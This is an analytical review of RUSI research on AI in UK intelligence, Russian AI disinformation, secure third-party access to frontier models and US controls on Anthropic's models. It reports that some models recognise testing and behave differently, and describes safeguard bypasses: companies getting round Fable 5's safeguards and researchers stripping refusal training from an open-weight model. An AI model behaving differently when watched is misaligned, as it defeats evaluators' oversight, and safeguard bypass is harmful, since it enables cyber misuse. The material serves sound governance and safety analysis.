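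Participants thought people should decide which signs would count as a warning of invasion, since judging an enemy's intent is hard to reduce to rules. Software could then watch for those signs. They thought people were also still needed to turn raw data into useful information, but doubted that people could keep up with the amount of data in 2040. Some expected human sources to become more important as faked material spread. Hüsch also reports a concern that decision-makers would have too little time to question the data. AI could help them keep up, but might leave them with less understanding of what they were approving.

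Participants disagreed about whether Roland's heavy use of AI was a strength. The AI would make analysis faster, but anyone who got into Roland's data could follow its troops. They compared this risk to a 2018 incident in which data from the fitness app Strava revealed military bases and patrol routes.

An exercise like this can reveal needs that planners have overlooked, such as reliable ways to prove that a government message is genuine, but it cannot show how likely the crisis is or how well AI would perform in it. The discussion was unclassified, and participants knew nothing of Roland's history or either state's capabilities. The 2040 date is also doubtful. Participants expected that by then agencies would combine datasets in hours or days, rather than the weeks it took at the time of the exercise, but at the current pace of AI development that could happen much sooner.

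### The costs of caution and error

Payne expresses more worry about slowness than the 2020 paper does. He thinks AI could help catch insider threats, combine satellite images with intercepts and social media, and let leaders test policies in simulations. He suggests that such models might help governments pre-empt cyberattacks or military escalation. This does not contradict the 2020 finding, which was about individuals. But wars are also rare, and he offers no evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be.

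He is more persuasive about what holds Britain back. Defence institutions decide slowly and prefer proven methods, and skilled staff can earn more elsewhere. Britain also has few companies that can build the most advanced systems, and computing power and energy are expensive, so it may end up depending on contractors or allies. He recommends investing in talent and research, working with other countries, and preparing for AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

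Babuta had made a similar point about delay in RUSI's *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats* (2020), warning that the agencies might fall behind hostile actors unless they could innovate "in a controlled way". The study also argued that states have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect people from known dangers, which could include adopting better tools. But it recognised that an error could lead to action against an innocent person, and participants in the Roland and Islay exercise thought early adopters might acquire unforeseen weaknesses.

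Nobody in this debate has measured whether caution does more harm than error, and the answer probably differs by task. GCHQ gives the example of a firewall, which has to block an attack before an analyst could approve it. If the firewall blocks harmless traffic, staff can usually restore the connection. A wrongful arrest or a false warning of invasion is much harder to undo, so an agency has good reason to wait for a person's judgement in those cases.

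### Russia's use of AI for disinformation

The case for speed depends partly on what hostile states are doing with AI. In *Exploring AI Adoption Among Russian Disinformation Actors*, a project sponsored by the European Media and Information Fund, RUSI studied how these actors regard the technology. Claudia Wallner, Simon Copeland and Antonio Giustozzi published the results in *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* in June 2025. They used a commercial monitoring platform to find relevant online channels, analysed what people wrote there about AI, and then looked closely at hacktivists and at channels linked to Wagner, the Russian private military company.

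Wallner and her co-authors found people sharing AI tools, recruiting skilled users of image generators and criticising crude fakes. Many were also frustrated with Russian models. Users complained that the Russian chatbots YandexGPT and GigaChat would not confirm that Crimea was part of Russia, and many still preferred Western tools. They concluded that AI was amplifying Russia's existing methods without replacing them.

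Public posts are good evidence of what these groups want and complain about, but weaker evidence of what they can do, because hacktivists have reasons to boast. The research also did not cover senior intelligence planners. In RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, Giustozzi doubted that AI would give Russia a decisive gain, because Russia would have to improve faster than its rivals. Wagner's success in Africa also depended on local media and influencers, and he thought Russia could not repeat it in Europe.

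Use of AI has spread. According to United24 Media, the European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and 27% of those it analysed involved AI-generated text, audio or video. The service attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia. These figures do not measure how many people the material persuaded. They support spending on ways to authenticate information, but they are weak evidence that intelligence agencies should accept more errors in their own analysis.

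### The study's influence

GCHQ's 2021 paper is the best evidence that the RUSI study influenced policy. GCHQ said that it took the study's findings into account and that, where AI made predictions about individuals, it expected to follow something like the augmented intelligence model that RUSI and others advocated. It also said it assessed intrusion when training AI on operational data and when using AI to analyse such data, which partly addresses the concern raised in the RUSI study about what happens to data after it is collected.

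The study may have mattered mainly because it gave independent support to a view that GCHQ already held. People from the agencies had supplied much of its evidence, and GCHQ was already saying in 2019 that it embraced AI "but not as a black box". Staff at Palantir were also promoting augmented intelligence by then.

The website about:intel welcomed GCHQ's openness but criticised its paper for offering vague ethics instead of concrete protections grounded in human rights. That criticism applies less to the RUSI study, which sets out the legal test for proportionality in detail.

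Oswald is still a fellow at RUSI, while Janjeva has left its staff. Babuta continued to do work for GCHQ after moving to CETaS, whose 2024 study the agency commissioned jointly with the Joint Intelligence Organisation. GCHQ gained researchers who already understood its work, but it was also returning to someone whose conclusions it had publicly endorsed.

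## Who should have access to the most advanced AI models

GCHQ's approach to AI that people cannot fully explain was to test it. Outsiders can test only the parts of a closed frontier model that the developer lets them access. RUSI's SAFA Taskforce studies how developers can give outside testers access to such models without making the models easier to steal or misuse.

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation other than its developer. Evaluators may check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it behaves deceptively, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. They include specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

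Evaluators who see only a model's answers can miss dangers, because they can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. In RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, Louise Marie Hurel reported that participants at a May 2026 event no longer thought this kind of testing was adequate for the most advanced models. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so evaluators may need to see a model's raw reasoning or internal workings.

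Developers have reason to hesitate before sharing a model, because they cannot take it back once copies are circulating. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

### Access levels and the Access–Risk Matrix

The taskforce's main publication is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society. They studied only closed models and did not cover access by regulators or police.

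They use three access levels that Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026:

- **AL1, or black-box access:** The evaluator can question the model and see its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** The evaluator can also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and may be able to give the model some extra training.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** The evaluator can see everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

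The Access–Risk Matrix pairs types of access, such as querying a model or reading its training data, with seven categories of risk and one possible outcome, weaponisation. Hurel and colleagues rate a pair high if the access is the main way the harm would occur, medium if it clearly helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows their ratings for three types of access.

| Risk | What happens | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Altering its internals |
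|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about its development to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself, which affects all its users | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent | High | Medium | High |
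| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information leaks by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone gets hold of an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

An evaluator who can only query the model is rated a high risk for safety bypass, because questions are the usual way to get round safeguards. The rating for theft is medium, since a large collection of answers can help a rival imitate the model but is not a copy of it. An evaluator who can alter the model's internals is rated a high risk for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and lingering access. Their changes stay in the model, whereas a successful trick question normally affects only one session.

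The ratings describe how much a type of access contributes to a harm, but not how likely or severe the harm would be. They also treat each type of access separately, although someone who can alter a model's internals can often read them too. A developer would therefore have to combine several rows to judge a real request.

### Controls and shared governance

Hurel and colleagues propose three kinds of control:

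- **Technical:** Evaluators would work in a secure environment from which they cannot export the model, and their logins would expire automatically.
- **Procedural:** Developers and evaluators would vet staff, log sessions and follow a checklist when a project ends.
- **Contractual:** Evaluators would have to destroy data afterwards, report breaches and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. Researchers who act in good faith would get legal protection.

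Developers alone are responsible for the technical controls. They share responsibility for the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones with evaluators, who are not solely responsible for any control. This makes practical sense because developers run the systems, but it also means that the company being evaluated largely controls what its evaluators can see.

The wider plan for shared governance has three "pillars". The first is a common language for describing levels of access and which tests need each level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows why this matters, since it commits developers to giving evaluators "sufficient access" without defining the term. The second is common practice, such as limiting access to what a test requires and agreeing in advance how to handle a breach. The third is for developers and evaluators to share information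 about incidents, update the matrix and coordinate across borders.

The plan is sensible, but Hurel and colleagues put nobody in charge of it. They only list several forums where the work could happen, including their own taskforce. They also do not propose a way to make a reluctant developer take part.

### How reliable the framework is

The ratings are expert judgements that nobody has yet validated against data from real evaluations. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive" and want others to collect that data. They acknowledge that their list of risks is incomplete, some threats are hypothetical, and developers keep much of the evidence private. Few of their real-world examples involve evaluators, and the LLaMA leak comes closest to doing so.

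The number of access types also varies within the paper. There are six in the executive summary, seven in the main text and eight rows in the matrix, which lists training data and evaluation data separately. This is mostly untidiness, but some other problems would affect anyone trying to use the framework:

- Each row of the matrix covers two access levels but has only one rating for each risk. A developer therefore cannot see how much the risk rises between AL1 and AL2, which is often the decision it faces.
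- Hurel and colleagues describe querying as one of the two least risky types of access overall, although they rate it high for safety bypass. Access to a model's settings has no high rating at all.
- The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, one of the most serious risks of letting evaluators alter a model. Some controls listed under other risks would help, such as confining any retraining to an isolated environment.

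The matrix also does not measure what an evaluator would learn from deeper access, so it cannot show whether a risk is worth taking. It does not compare the danger from evaluators with existing dangers either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, a well-supervised evaluator may add little to the risk of theft by a state.

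Google paid for the project. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* page lists one member from Google, one from Google DeepMind and none from any other frontier developer. Google decides who may test its own models, so it has an interest in what counts as reasonable access. METR, Irregular and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, also had members on the taskforce, and evaluators generally benefit from wider access.

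The first recommendation in RUSI's online summary of the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, so the paper does not read like a defence of secrecy. Google's funding is more likely to have affected the choice of question, since a developer has more reason to fund research on how evaluators might endanger its models than on what developers withhold from evaluators.

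According to the paper's disclaimers, its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of RUSI or Google, and its contents are general information, not advice. Hurel and colleagues disclose that they used an AI language model, which they do not name, for early literature review, proofreading and suggestions on how to present the matrix.

### The American controls on Anthropic's models

A month after the paper appeared, the US government showed that it could override any arrangement between a developer and its users. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's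 own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Unnamed officials gave the government's case in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. They also said Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously, although it knew this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

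Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

Anthropic has the better public evidence on the technical question, because it named the models it compared and the officials offered nothing as specific. But the company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had information it could not publish. Even a minor flaw in such a capable model could justify an urgent call to its developer, but it is harder to see why it justified cutting off every foreign user.

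The controls lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

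This was Anthropic's second major dispute with the government in 2026. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Hurel's criticism of the controls

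Hurel responded to the June order in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a RUSI commentary published that month while the controls were still in force. She argued that the United States was "securitising" access to frontier AI, which means treating it as a threat so grave that a small group may settle it outside normal politics. Her main evidence was the executive order of 2 June. It asks developers to voluntarily show the government certain models before anyone else sees them, but the threshold for which models count is classified. She contrasted this with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and test models are set out in published law.

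Hurel expected three consequences. Access would fragment, with different rules for each company and group of users. Other countries would feel excluded and turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, or try to build their own. Developers that negotiated with Washington individually would find it harder to resist political pressure.

She is most persuasive on process, because developers' customers and allied governments cannot challenge criteria they cannot see. Her evidence that American controls drive other countries away is weaker. One of her examples, the regional model Latam-GPT, dates from February 2026, before the order, so it reflects a trend that had already begun. Anthropic's promises to the government fit her third concern quite well, though the company also called for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

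Hurel proposes a published standard for access, including the criteria that trigger a government review. She accepts that governments will keep some details secret and that standards take time to write, so she suggests agreeing on basic terms and disclosures first. She also concedes that a standard would not remove political pressure on developers, although it would make that pressure easier to resist.

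### British testers lose and regain access

Events in September supported Hurel's concern about allies. The UK's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only with their developers' agreement. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing.

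On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). One official said the policy applied "because they're American companies".

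A government needs time to repair its systems if a new model can find weaknesses in them. But giving an allied institute access adds little risk if the institute keeps the model secure, and it may notice problems that American testers miss.

The White House withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher links the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Public reports show no further change by early December, so American developers can again let the institute test models before release.

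That access still depends on the developers' consent and the US government's tolerance. Smith (2026), in a critical article titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the British government proposed giving itself broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a law would strengthen Britain's position, but it would be hard to enforce against an American company if the US government objected.

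### Criminal use of open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled every copy. Nobody can do that with open-weight models, which the SAFA Taskforce did not study. George Balston, a taskforce member from AVERI, discussed them in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* in September 2026. He argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to criminals' use of these models before that use becomes routine.

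Balston is concerned that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to avoid. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers at Palisade Research removed that training from one of Meta's smaller models in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. A company that hosts a model can filter out dangerous requests and answers, but Balston looked at the public documentation of five prominent hosting companies and found none that described a mandatory filter covering every request and answer.

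Criminals can also avoid hosting companies by running a model themselves. Balston estimates that the equipment to run a leading open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Those prices would deter most individuals but not a large fraud network.

Most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models, as Balston acknowledges. This may be partly because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own services and publish reports on misuse, while no developer can monitor a model running on a criminal's own machines. In those cases the police would also have no AI company to ask for records, and would need to get evidence from the equipment itself or the suspects' communications. These difficulties are a good reason to settle the legal position early, even though the scale of the problem is still unknown.
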